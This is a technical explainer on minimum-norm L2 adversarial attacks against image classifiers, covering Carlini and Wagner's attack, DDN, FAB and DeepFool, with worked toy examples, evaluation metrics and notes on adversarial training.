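# Comparing minimum-norm L2 adversarial attacks: Carlini and Wagner, DDN, FAB and ALMA

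## What a minimum-norm attack looks for and how its strength is measured

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues first noticed the effect in networks that classify images, where the change can be too small for a person to see. The change is called a perturbation, and a procedure that searches for one is called an attack. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and the L2 version measures size by Euclidean length.

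Researchers run these attacks mainly to measure how robust a network is. A network is more robust than another if fooling it takes larger perturbations. A weak attack returns larger perturbations than necessary, which makes the network look more robust than it is.

For the L2 norm, the usual reference point is Carlini and Wagner's (2016) effective but slow attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) introduced DDN, a much faster attack, in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, and Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) introduced ALMA in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*. Each paper reports results that match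 or beat earlier attacks in most of its tests. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench* that papers in this field test on different networks, with different implementations and different amounts of computation, which makes these results less informative than they sound.

### The formal problem

Take an image x with n pixel values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and call its true class y. The network computes one score per class, the logits, and predicts the class with the largest. The margin is the logit of y minus the largest other logit, so it is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. A minimum-norm L2 attack tries to find the perturbation δ that solves:

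minimise ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²)

subject to margin(x + δ) < 0

and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i.

The last line keeps the result a valid image. Turning one greyscale pixel from black to white is a perturbation of length 1, and changing one pixel by a single level in an 8-bit image is a perturbation of length 1/255. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues show a photograph of a curly-coated retriever that a network classifies as a microwave after a perturbation of length 0.7. L2 length is a convenient stand-in for human perception, and nobody in this literature claims that the two match exactly.

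All four attacks assume white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the model's architecture and every weight. The attacker can then compute gradients, which measure how the logits change as each pixel changes.

The problem above is untargeted, meaning that any wrong class will do. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class, which is harder, so targeted and untargeted distances are not comparable. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues ran DDN for 1,000 iterations on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The mean length was 1.42 for untargeted attacks, 1.95 for targeted attacks averaged over all nine wrong classes, and 2.53 for targeted attacks when they kept only the hardest class for each image.

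### Why every attack gives only an upper bound

You can check an attack's output by running the network once on the perturbed image. If the network misclassifies the image, the true minimum perturbation is no longer than the one the attack found, and it may be much shorter. Carlini and Wagner describe attacks as giving an upper bound on robustness and proofs as giving a lower bound.

The problem is hard to solve because it is not convex. In a convex problem, every point on the straight line between two permitted solutions is also permitted, and a search that keeps going downhill ends at the best one. Misclassification can break this condition even for a linear classifier if there are at least three classes, because one wrong class may lie to the left of the image and another to the right, with correctly classified points in between. For a linear classifier, the attacker can solve the problem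 separately for each wrong class and keep the smallest perturbation. This is not enough for a neural network, whose boundaries between classes are curved or kinked. A search that follows gradients can stop at the nearest point on one part of a boundary even though another part is closer to the image. Attackers therefore often use restarts, repeating the search from other starting points and keeping the best result.

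Exact methods exist, but Croce and Hein note that the problem is NP-hard and that exact solvers do not scale to networks of commonly used sizes. Many solvers treat each unit of the network as either on or off, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of units. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), the Reluplex solver can take a few hours on a single input for a network with 300 hidden units. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), sped this up by two to three orders of magnitude, but still on small MNIST networks.

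At least one study has checked an attack against proven minima. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) started from the output of Carlini and Wagner's attack and used Reluplex to search for smaller perturbations, on ten MNIST digits with nine target classes each. Some searches ran out of time, and the study covered the L1 and L-infinity norms rather than L2. So the true minimum is usually unknown for L2 attacks on networks of ordinary size, and attacks have to be judged against each other by which one finds the smaller perturbation on the same image and network.

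### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses attacked images, whereas regular training uses only unmodified ones. Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), describe adversarial training as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the permitted perturbation that most increases the network's loss (its training error). The outer problem is to adjust the weights to reduce that worst-case loss.

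A norm determines which perturbations are permitted. L2 training uses perturbations up to a set Euclidean length, while L-infinity training limits how much each pixel can change but not how many pixels change. For example, changing every pixel of a 28 × 28 image by 0.3 gives a perturbation with an L-infinity size of 0.3 and an L2 length of 8.4.

A network that is robust in one norm may not be robust in another. Croce and Hein attacked an MNIST network trained to resist L-infinity perturbations. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3, none of the attacks they tried brought its accuracy below 87%. FAB with 100 restarts, however, cut its accuracy to 0.2% using perturbations with an L2 norm of at most 2.

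An attack that does well on regularly trained networks can do badly on adversarially trained ones, so Rony, Granger and colleagues test on both. One possible cause of the poor performance is gradient masking, in which a network has adversarial examples but its gradients are little help in finding them.

### Minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks

Many attacks instead use a fixed budget: they start from a chosen size ε and look for any perturbation within it that causes an error. The best-known example is projected gradient descent (PGD), which steps along the gradient of the loss and shortens the perturbation to ε whenever it grows longer. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues explain that this task is easier because an attack can enforce a limit on length just by shortening the perturbation, while no equally simple operation enforces misclassification.

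A minimum-norm attack solves a harder problem than a fixed-budget attack, but it gives more information. If it finds a perturbation of length 0.7 for an image, the network fails on that image at every budget ε of 0.7 or more, and the attack found no failure at a smaller budget. The lengths from a single run over a test set give the whole robust accuracy curve, which shows the accuracy under attack at each ε. A fixed-budget attack gives one point of the curve per run.

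How much time this saves depends on how many values of ε one wants to test. In Croce and Hein's L2 test on MNIST, with 100 restarts for both attacks, PGD took 3,825 seconds to cover five values and FAB took 1,613 seconds to cover all five. PGD averaged about 765 seconds per value, so it may be the better choice for testing only one.

A fixed-budget attack can also be turned into a minimum-norm one by running it at many values of ε to find the smallest that works. Rony, Granger and colleagues did this with APGD, a later variant of PGD. On MNIST, this search needed about 12,000 forward passes per image, compared with 1,000 for the longer version of ALMA.

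### Success, distance and cost

For an image x, d(x) is the length of the perturbation that the attack finds. It is infinite if the attack finds none, and 0 if the network already misclassifies x. The success rate at budget ε is the share of images with d(x) ≤ ε, and robust accuracy is one minus that share. When a paper on minimum-norm attacks gives a success rate without a budget, the rate is the share of images for which the attack found an adversarial perturbation of any length.

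To sum up the lengths in one number, papers report a mean or a median. The mean has a serious flaw, because it usually covers successful attacks only. Imagine ten images, eight easy and two hard:

| | Eight easy images | Two hard images | Success rate | Mean over successes | Median, failures infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1.0 each | 4.0 each | 100% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Attack B | 1.2 each | none found | 80% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

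Attack B is worse on every image, but its mean perturbation norm is lower because the mean leaves out the images where the attack fails, and those would have raised it.

This happens with real attacks. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues gave Carlini and Wagner's attack 100 iterations per MNIST image, split two ways, and looked at the hardest target class. One setting succeeded on 31.7% of images with a mean length of 2.61, and the other on 69.9% with a mean of 5.01. Judged by the mean alone, the first setting looks better, even though it failed on more than two-thirds of the images. DDN, also with 100 iterations, succeeded on every image with a mean of 2.60, so a table without success rates would make it look about equal to an attack that mostly failed.

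Another case is the L-infinity-trained MNIST network, where Croce and Hein report a mean of 1.76 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 1.12 for FAB. The 1.76 makes Carlini and Wagner's attack look stronger than it was, because the attack still left 46.8% accuracy at length 3. If it had succeeded on all those remaining images, at lengths above 3, the robust accuracy figures imply that its mean would have been above 2.

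The median distance handles failed attacks better, because they can count as very long perturbations. It is the value of ε at which half the images are misclassified, which is where the robust accuracy curve crosses 50%. Papers differ in how they treat failures. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues assign each failure the distance from the image to a uniform grey one. Rony, Granger and colleagues leave the median undefined when an attack fails too often, as Carlini and Wagner's attack did on one MNIST network, with a success rate of 3%.

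The median also doesn't measure how well an attack does on the harder half of the images. If attack B in the table had failed on four images instead of two, its median would still be 1.2, but its full curve would flatten out at 40% accuracy. When a paper prints the full curve, it is therefore better to look at that than at the median.

Comparisons of attacks also measure how much computation each one uses. A forward pass evaluates the network and a backward pass computes a gradient. Rony, Granger and colleagues count these passes instead of seconds because the count does not depend on hardware or on how well the code is optimised. Cinà and colleagues add the two counts and call the total the number of queries.

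Forward and backward passes are a better measure of an attack's computation than iterations, because the number of passes per iteration varies between attacks. One hundred iterations of DDN or ALMA take 100 forward and 100 backward passes. For 100 iterations of FAB on a ten-class problem, Rony, Granger and colleagues count 201 forward and 1,000 backward passes, since FAB needs a gradient for every class. Croce and Hein, who introduced FAB, count two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, or roughly 300 passes in total. They add that one backward pass can in principle compute all the class gradients, although this takes much more computation when there are many classes.

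### A toy problem with a known answer

It helps to have one case where the true minimum is known. Take an image with two pixels and a linear classifier with two classes. Let the perturbation be (a, b), and suppose the margin is

margin = 2 − 3a − 4b.

With no perturbation the margin is 2, so the classifier is right. Its decision boundary is the line 3a + 4b = 2. We ignore the limits on pixel values for now.

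The shortest way to a straight line is at a right angle to it, which here means moving in the direction (3, 4). That direction has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so each unit of movement along it lowers the margin by 5. The margin has to fall by 2, and the distance is therefore 2/5 = 0.4. Scaling (3, 4) to that length gives

(a, b) = (0.24, 0.32).

This perturbation lowers the margin by 3 × 0.24 + 4 × 0.32 = 0.72 + 1.28 = 2. No shorter perturbation can work, because no direction lowers the margin by more than 5 per unit of length. Changing only the first pixel takes a perturbation of length 0.67, and changing only the second takes 0.5. Changing both equally takes about 0.404, so an attack can easily come within a few per cent of the minimum without finding it.

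At (0.24, 0.32) the margin is zero, so the classes are tied. Croce and Hein count a tie as an error, but Rony, Granger and colleagues require a negative margin. An attack therefore has to go slightly further under the second definition, though the difference is negligible in practice.

Pixel limits can have a larger effect. If the second pixel were already bright and could rise by only 0.2, the shortest successful perturbation would be (0.4, 0.2), with length 0.447.

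*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this right-angle step to attack neural networks. It approximates the network's boundary as straight, steps to that approximation, and repeats until the prediction changes. One step is enough on the toy problem, where the approximation is exact, but on a real network the result is not guaranteed to be the minimum, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes.

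## Carlini and Wagner: a penalty whose weight is searched

Carlini and Wagner address the minimum-norm problem by using gradient descent to minimize the squared length of the perturbation plus a weighted penalty for leaving the image correctly classified. The best weight differs from image to image, so the attack searches for it by running the descent several times with different weights.

### The earlier attack and defensive distillation

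Szegedy and colleagues had already used a weighted sum in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They minimised the network's loss on a chosen wrong class plus c times the length of the perturbation, and searched over c. They used L-BFGS, a general optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. They noted that this procedure would give the exact minimum if the loss were convex, but gives only an approximation for neural networks.

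Defensive distillation appeared to defeat this attack and others of the time. The defender trains one network, then trains a second network of the same design on the first one's output probabilities instead of the plain labels. During training, both networks divide their logits by a constant T, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. The defender then uses the second network without this division. Papernot and colleagues reported in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) that distillation cut the success rate of attacks from 95.89% to 0.45% on one network and from 87.89% to 5.11% on another.

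Carlini and Wagner traced the apparent robustness to rounding, a simple case of gradient masking. Training with the logits divided by T = 100 and then dropping the division leaves them about 100 times larger. In their test, the logits' absolute values summed to 5.8 on average for the ordinary network and 482 for the distilled one. With logits that large, the probability of each wrong class is so small that 32-bit arithmetic usually rounds both it and the gradient to zero. L-BFGS then has no direction to follow and stops.

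Defensive distillation had not removed the adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner (2016) had already shown this in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, where they modified an existing attack to shrink the logits first and succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images. Their new attack works on the logits directly and succeeded on every image. Distillation raised the new attack's mean targeted distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST, and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Carlini and Wagner call this benefit marginal, which seems fair for MNIST and a little harsh for CIFAR-10. They also found that L-BFGS works on distilled networks when it minimises their objective, so changing the objective was enough to break the defence.

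### The objective

In its untargeted form, the attack looks for the perturbation δ that solves:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(margin(x + δ), −κ)

Here c is the penalty weight and κ is the confidence parameter. With κ = 0, the penalty falls with the margin and reaches zero at the boundary, beyond which only the perturbation's length matters. With κ above zero, the penalty keeps falling until the margin reaches −κ, so the attack returns a longer perturbation, and the network misclassifies the perturbed input more decisively. κ should therefore be 0 when measuring minimum distance. Carlini and Wagner used examples with κ above zero to show that a perturbation built on an undefended network can also fool a distilled one. The targeted version of the attack replaces the margin with the largest other logit minus the target class's logit.

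Carlini and Wagner chose this penalty after comparing seven candidates on MNIST. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss and the most common choice in earlier attacks, gave perturbations about 25% longer for randomly chosen target classes. Another candidate, which took the same difference between classes but used probabilities instead of logits, succeeded only 44% of the time.

A trained network is often almost certain about an unmodified image, so its probabilities barely change with small perturbations there but change sharply near the boundary. For the cross-entropy penalty, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A weight large enough to start the descent is therefore about 500,000 times too large at the boundary. Logits change much more evenly. Along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example,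 the target class's logit was close to linear, with a correlation above 0.9, so one weight can work for the whole descent.

### Keeping the pixels valid

Each pixel also has to stay between 0 and 1. An attack could clip the pixels after every step, but this interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner instead write each pixel of the perturbed image as

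xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

and search over w. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so every value of w gives a valid pixel. For the better penalties, this made little difference to the distances compared with clipping.

Carlini and Wagner minimise the objective with Adam, an optimiser that sets the size of each variable's steps using running averages of its gradient and squared gradient. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions, but Adam needed substantially fewer iterations.

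The tanh formula makes very dark and very bright pixels respond slowly. A pixel with value p changes at a rate of 2p(1 − p) per unit of w, which is 0.5 for mid-grey and almost zero for black. The code released by Carlini (2016), *l2_attack.py*, starts a black pixel at a w of about −7.6. With the default settings, one iteration typically moves w by 0.01 or less, so the pixel needs around 650 iterations to reach a brightness of 0.1. This delay hardly matters in a run of 10,000 iterations but matters a lot in a run of 100, especially on MNIST, where most pixels are black.

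### The toy problem

The toy classifier from the previous section has the margin 2 − 3a − 4b, and the shortest perturbation that reaches its boundary is (0.24, 0.32), with length 0.4. Without the tanh step, and with κ = 0, the attack minimises

a² + b² + c · max(2 − 3a − 4b, 0).

While the margin is positive, the gradient of the squared length is (2a, 2b) and the gradient of the penalty is (−3c, −4c). They cancel at (a, b) = (1.5c, 2c). This point lies in the right direction, 2.5c from the image, and the margin there is 2 − 12.5c.

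If c is below 0.16, that margin is still positive, so the minimiser stops short of the boundary and the attack fails. At c = 0.16 the minimiser reaches the boundary, and for any larger c it stays there, because going further would lengthen the perturbation without reducing the penalty, which is already zero.

The attack does not know the value 0.16 in advance. Carlini's code multiplies the weight by ten until an attempt succeeds, and then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest weight that failed and the smallest that succeeded. If the very first weight succeeds, it halves the weight until one fails. Each attempt starts again from the original image. Starting from 0.01, and counting a tie as an error, nine steps on the toy problem go like this:

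| Step | Weight c | Length of the minimiser | Margin | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 1.875 | no |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | no |
| 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | yes |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0 | yes |
| 5 | 0.325 | 0.4 | 0 | yes |
| 6 | 0.213 | 0.4 | 0 | yes |
| 7 | 0.156 | 0.391 | 0.047 | no |
| 8 | 0.184 | 0.4 | 0 | yes |
| 9 | 0.170 | 0.4 | 0 | yes |

The threshold of 0.16 is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable objective gets worse as the constraint tightens. Lowering the toy margin by m takes a perturbation of length m/5, whose squared length is m²/25. This grows at a rate of 2m/25 per unit of margin, which is 0.16 at the boundary, where m = 2. If c is below 0.16, the last bit of margin adds more squared length than it removes from the penalty, so the minimiser stops short of the boundary. If c is above 0.16, going all the way to the boundary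 gives a lower total.

A finite weight is enough only because the penalty has a corner at the boundary, where it abruptly stops falling. If the penalty were the square of the margin, it would flatten out smoothly, and the minimiser on the toy problem would have length 10c/(1 + 25c), which is 0.385 at c = 1 and still slightly below 0.4 at c = 100. Penalty methods generally solve the problem several times, increasing the weight until the result satisfies the constraint. Rony, Granger and colleagues point out that these methods often become ill-conditioned, meaning that the objective is very steep in some directions and very flat in others, which slows gradient descent.

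### Why too large a weight still hurts

On the toy problem, every weight above 0.16 gives the same minimiser, so the last six steps of the search do not improve the result. These extra steps can help on a real network because gradient descent approaches the minimiser iteratively and may not reach it.

A heavy penalty can make the descent overshoot the boundary. Just before the toy boundary, the gradient of the squared length has length 0.8 and the gradient of the penalty has length 5c. With c = 1, the net push towards the boundary is 5 − 0.8 = 4.2, while just past it the pull back towards the image is only 0.8. A descent with fixed steps therefore goes well past the boundary and returns slowly. With c = 0.17, the net push is only 0.05, so the descent can settle close to the boundary. Adam rescales its steps, so these exact ratios don't apply to the real attack, but a heavy penalty still dominates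 the direction of each step.

Direction is probably the bigger problem. On the toy problem, the direction that lowers the margin fastest is also the shortest way to the boundary, but the two can differ when the boundary is curved. Carlini and Wagner found that a large weight often makes the first steps too greedy, lowering the penalty as quickly as possible without regard to the perturbation's length. The descent can then get stuck at a distant part of the boundary.

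In their MNIST test, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but found longer perturbations. They recommend the smallest weight that succeeds. This gave a distance within 5% of the best weight they tried in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases. Since the rule doesn't always give the shortest perturbation, it helps that Carlini's code returns the adversarial example with the shortest perturbation found in any iteration of any search step.

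### How much the best weight varies

Rony, Hafemann and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST with nine search steps and recorded the best weight for each image. The weights ranged from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁵ (32), a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained networks often needed higher weights than normally trained ones.

The toy problem suggests why. For a straight boundary at distance d, where the margin's gradient has length g, the multiplier is 2d/g, which here is 2 × 0.4/5 = 0.16. The multiplier grows with d, which adversarial training is meant to increase. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the network's predictions unchanged but makes g 100 times larger and the multiplier 100 times smaller. So no single weight can suit every network, or even every image on one network.

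### What the search costs

Carlini and Wagner used 20 search steps of 10,000 iterations each to compare their penalties. The more common setting is nine steps of up to 10,000 iterations, the default in Carlini's code and in Foolbox, a library of attacks. In MindSpore, a machine-learning framework, the defaults are five steps of up to 1,000 (*Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner*). So if two papers compare against "C&W" with default settings, one could allow it 90,000 iterations per image and the other 5,000.

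Most of those 90,000 iterations bring only small improvements. In 92% of Carlini and Wagner's runs, Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 iterations. Implementations can save time by stopping a search step once the objective no longer improves. In tests by Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, the attack with early stopping used an average of about 54,000 gradient computations on MNIST, 36,000 on CIFAR-10 and 21,000 on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

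In Carlini and Wagner's own tests on regularly trained networks, their attack's mean distance was 1.36 on MNIST, against 2.11 for DeepFool, and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, against 0.85. Some of this lead may come from extra computation. They attacked all nine wrong classes separately and kept the easiest, and they describe their attack as typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 attacks.

With few iterations available, the attack has to shorten either the search for a weight or each descent. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues tried both in the 100-iteration runs mentioned earlier, after tuning the learning rate and the starting weight for each dataset. A single run of 100 iterations uses one weight for every image, which is bound to be wrong for many of them. Four search steps of 25 iterations allow some adjustment, but each descent is very short and the search covers little of the range of weights.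 If the search starts at 1, their tuned value for MNIST, Carlini's rule can only lower the weight to 0.125, which is 256 times the smallest best weight they recorded.

Both options gave longer perturbations than the full attack. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, the mean distance was 0.47 for the full attack, 0.99 for one run of 100 iterations and 1.58 for four runs of 25. On MNIST, the means were 1.40, 1.59 and 1.74, and the single run also failed on 0.6% of images. The best learning rates on MNIST were 0.1 for the single run and 0.5 for the four short ones, far above the usual 0.01. These high rates may be partly due to slow-moving black pixels, though MNIST also requires perturbations several times longer than CIFAR-10 does.

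A short run of this attack is therefore a poor test of robustness, and probably a worse one on adversarially trained networks. A starting weight tuned on a regularly trained network may be too low for them, and a short search may not raise it far enough. The full attack avoids most of this problem, but Rony, Hafemann and colleagues needed more than 35 hours to run it on 1,000 ImageNet images with one graphics card. They considered that impractical for adversarial training, which needs fresh adversarial examples at every training step.

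## DDN: adjusting the direction and the size of the perturbation separately

DDN (Decoupled Direction and Norm) sets the length of the perturbation directly, as a radius around the original image, instead of controlling it through a penalty weight. At every iteration, the attack turns the perturbation towards higher loss, then shrinks the radius if the network already misclassifies the perturbed image and enlarges it if not. A single run replaces the series of descents that Carlini and Wagner's attack performs with different weights.

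### One iteration

The attack starts at the original image with a radius of 1. Each iteration has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image and rescale it to length 1.
2. Add α times this direction to the current perturbation, where α is the step size.
3. Multiply the radius by 0.95 if the network misclassified the current image, and by 1.05 if it did not.
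4. Rescale the new perturbation so that its length equals the radius. This projects it onto a sphere around the original image.
5. Clip each pixel to the range from 0 to 1 and round it to one of the 256 levels of an 8-bit image.

The attack returns the misclassified image with the shortest perturbation. The targeted version moves against the gradient of the target class's loss.

Step 3 needs no extra forward pass because the one used to compute the gradient already gives the prediction. In step 4, DDN, unlike PGD, also lengthens perturbations that are shorter than the radius. Clipping can then make a perturbation shorter than the radius, and the attack compares the lengths after clipping when it picks the best image.

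Rony, Hafemann and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about step 2. The algorithm adds each step to a running sum that is never rescaled, while the text and diagram add it to the current, rescaled perturbation. The list above follows the text. The choice matters because the running sum can grow to a length of about 50 in 100 iterations, and a late step of 0.01 would then barely change its direction.

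Rounding in every iteration ensures that the result is a valid 8-bit image, but it restricts the search. The ImageNet network used to test DDN takes images with about 268,000 pixel values. A perturbation of length 0.3 spread evenly over them would change each by about 0.15 of a level, and rounding would erase it. If every changed value moves by exactly one level, a perturbation of length 0.3 can change only about 5,900 values.

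### The gradient and the step size

Carlini and Wagner avoided cross-entropy because its gradient is far smaller at the original image than at the boundary. DDN can use it because step 1 keeps only the gradient's direction. Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the perturbation's length in a weighted sum. DDN avoids this problem because it never adds the two together, and the radius depends only on the predicted class.

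The step size α falls from 1 to 0.01 along a cosine curve, fastest in the middle and more slowly at either end. If the radius is 0.4, a step of 1 is two and a half times as long as the perturbation, so the new direction mostly follows the latest gradient. At the same radius, a step of 0.01 can turn the perturbation by at most 1.4 degrees. The attack therefore tries very different directions early on and makes small corrections at the end.

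### Where the 5% comes from

Rony, Hafemann and colleagues chose the factor so that 100 iterations would be enough to reach the smallest possible perturbation. That is a change of one level, or 1/255, in one pixel. Any change between 0.5 and 1.5 levels rounds to one level, so the radius only has to fall below 1.5/255, or about 0.0059. If the starting radius is ε₀ and each of K iterations cuts it by a fraction γ, the condition is

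ε₀(1 − γ)ᴷ < 1.5/255.

With ε₀ = 1 and K = 100, γ has to be above 0.0501, rounded to 0.05 in the paper. The rounded value just misses the target, since 100 cuts of 5% leave a radius of 0.00592 and the limit is 0.00588. The first iteration also raises the radius, because the network classifies the original image correctly. Neither point matters much in practice, as few images lie that close to a boundary.

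By the same formula, the factor γ could be as small as 0.005 for 1,000 iterations but would need to be 0.40 for ten. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues kept it at 0.05 for their runs of 300 and 1,000 iterations, although a smaller factor would have met the same condition.

### The toy problem

The toy classifier has the margin 2 − 3a − 4b, and its boundary is 0.4 from the original image. The gradient points the same way everywhere, so the first step already gives the right direction and only the radius is left to find. Without rounding, and counting a tie as an error, the run goes like this:

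| Iteration | Radius | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | yes |
| 2 | 0.998 | yes |
| 10 | 0.662 | yes |
| 19 | 0.417 | yes |
| 20 | 0.396 | no |
| 21 | 0.416 | yes |
| 22 | 0.395 | no |
| 51 | 0.4007 | yes |
| 52 | 0.3807 | no |
| 53 | 0.3997 | no |
| 54 | 0.4197 | yes |

From iteration 19 the radius moves back and forth across the boundary. One cut and one rise multiply it by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so it shrinks by 0.25% every two iterations. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues point out that this drift makes the search for the best length finer. The successful radii fall from 0.417 to 0.4007. At iteration 53 the radius is slightly too small, which causes two failures in a row, and the next rise takes it back to almost 0.42. It then drifts down again and reaches 0.4002 at iteration 92, which is the best result in 100 iterations and 0.05% above the true minimum.

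Each sweep takes about 40 iterations, which can limit precision on a real network, where the direction also keeps changing and the finest corrections come last. In the toy run, the last six iterations try only radii of 0.417 and above or 0.398 and below. If the attack had found the right direction only then, its result would have been more than 4% too long.

A factor that shrinks during the run would reduce this problem. Pintor, Roli and colleagues make this change in FMN, their extension of DDN to other norms, in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*. Liu and Cao argue in *Self-adaptive Norm Update for Faster Gradient-based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that a fixed factor also slows the approach to the boundary. Their variant increases the factor when the last two images fall on the same side of the boundary and decreases it when they fall on opposite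 sides. In untargeted attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 70 iterations of the variant gave shorter mean perturbations than 100 iterations of DDN, by about 1% at most. Liu and Cao set the variant's starting factor separately for each dataset but left DDN's at 0.05, so some of the gain may come from tuning.

### Starting radius and number of iterations

Because the radius changes by only 5% per iteration, a short run covers a narrow range of lengths. Ten iterations from a radius of 1 can take the radius no lower than 0.66 and no higher than 1.63. On the toy problem, such a run returns a perturbation 65% too long, even though its direction is exactly right. An older version of Foolbox ran DDN for ten iterations by default, but the current default is 100.

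The starting radius matters for the same reason. SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.advlib_attacks.advlib_ddn* gives a default of 8/255, or about 0.03, instead of 1. If the radius grows by 5% per iteration, the toy run would first cross the boundary at iteration 53. An image that needs a perturbation of length 2.5, which is plausible on an adversarially trained MNIST network, would take 90 iterations instead of 19. With a budget of 100, that leaves only about 10 iterations to improve the direction.

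In untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, Liu and Cao measured a mean distance for DDN of 0.190 after 50 iterations, 0.168 after 100 and 0.166 after 1,000. With 50 iterations the radius cannot fall below 0.085, which probably accounts for part of the drop from 50 to 100 iterations. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, the mean fell from 0.774 after 100 iterations to 0.623 after 1,000. The radius can reach these values well within 100 iterations, so most of that improvement probably came from better directions. One hundred iterations may therefore be enough only for easy attacks.

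### What replaces the penalty weight

At the nearest point of a smooth boundary, the perturbation is parallel to the gradient of the margin, as long as no pixel is at its limit. Carlini and Wagner's attack also needs a penalty weight to balance the lengths of these two vectors. DDN needs no such weight because the radius fixes the length of the perturbation and step 1 discards the length of the gradient, so only their directions have to match.

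DDN still has to find the right radius for each image, but this search is easier because the radius is a distance in pixel values and doesn't depend on the steepness of the logits. DDN can cut the radius tenfold in 45 iterations, meanwhile improving the direction instead of starting again from the original image. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues used the same starting radius, factor and step sizes in all their attack tests.

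DDN can still settle on a part of the boundary that isn't the closest to the original input. Wherever the sphere is tangent to the boundary, the gradient is parallel to the perturbation, so further steps don't change its direction.

### What the method gives up

Cross-entropy makes DDN sensitive to the scale of the logits. Multiplying the toy classifier's logits by 100 would lower the wrong class's probability at the original image to about 10⁻⁸⁷, and the gradient would round to zero, as it did for earlier attacks on distilled networks. A zero gradient has no direction for rescaling to recover, and the printed algorithm would divide zero by zero. In FMN, Pintor and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the difference between logits because saturation affects the difference less.

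With more than two classes, milder rescaling of the logits can also change the direction of the step. The cross-entropy gradient is a sum of the directions towards all the wrong classes, weighted by their probabilities. If the logits of two wrong classes differ by 1, the more likely class has 2.7 times the weight. Dividing all logits by 100 makes the weights almost equal, so the step points between the two classes. Multiplying them by 10 gives the more likely class 22,000 times the weight. DDN can therefore return different perturbations for two networks that predict the same classes.

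Step 4 makes this form of the attack specific to the L2 norm, for which rescaling gives the nearest point on the sphere. Other norms need different projections. Pintor and colleagues add that forcing every perturbation to the full radius hinders the search, especially for norms that favour changing only a few pixels.

### Adversarial training with DDN

Unlike Carlini and Wagner's full attack, a run of 100 DDN iterations is fast enough to repeat at every training step. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues trained networks on DDN's adversarial examples, shortening any perturbation longer than 2.4 on MNIST or 1 on CIFAR-10. Madry and colleagues' method instead trains on the perturbation with the highest loss within a fixed radius. On the toy problem with a limit of 1, DDN would supply a training image near the boundary, at distance 0.4 and with a margin of about zero, while the worst case is (0.6,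 0.8), with a margin of −3. DDN training is meant to push the boundary outwards from wherever it currently lies. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues concede that it lacks the theoretical guarantees of Madry's method, but note that Madry's method only approximates the worst case in practice. When they limited attacks on MNIST to a length of 1.5, their network kept 87.2% accuracy and Madry's kept 67.3%. This comparison can't settle which kind of training example is better, because Pintor and colleagues list Madry's network as L-infinity-trained. The DDN-trained network's lead may owe much to its training against L2 perturbations.

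## FAB: projecting onto a linear approximation of the decision boundary

FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) uses both the length and direction of the gradient to estimate how far away the decision boundary is, whereas DDN finds the distance by trial and error. At each iteration, FAB treats the boundary as flat, moves the current image to it, and corrects the move to keep the result close to the original image. The idea comes from DeepFool, which is simpler and faster but returns larger perturbations.

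### DeepFool

DeepFool starts at the original image and looks at each wrong class k in turn. Call the logit of the true class minus the logit of class k the lead over k. If this lead fell at a constant rate, the boundary with class k would be at a distance of

lead over k ÷ length of the lead's gradient.

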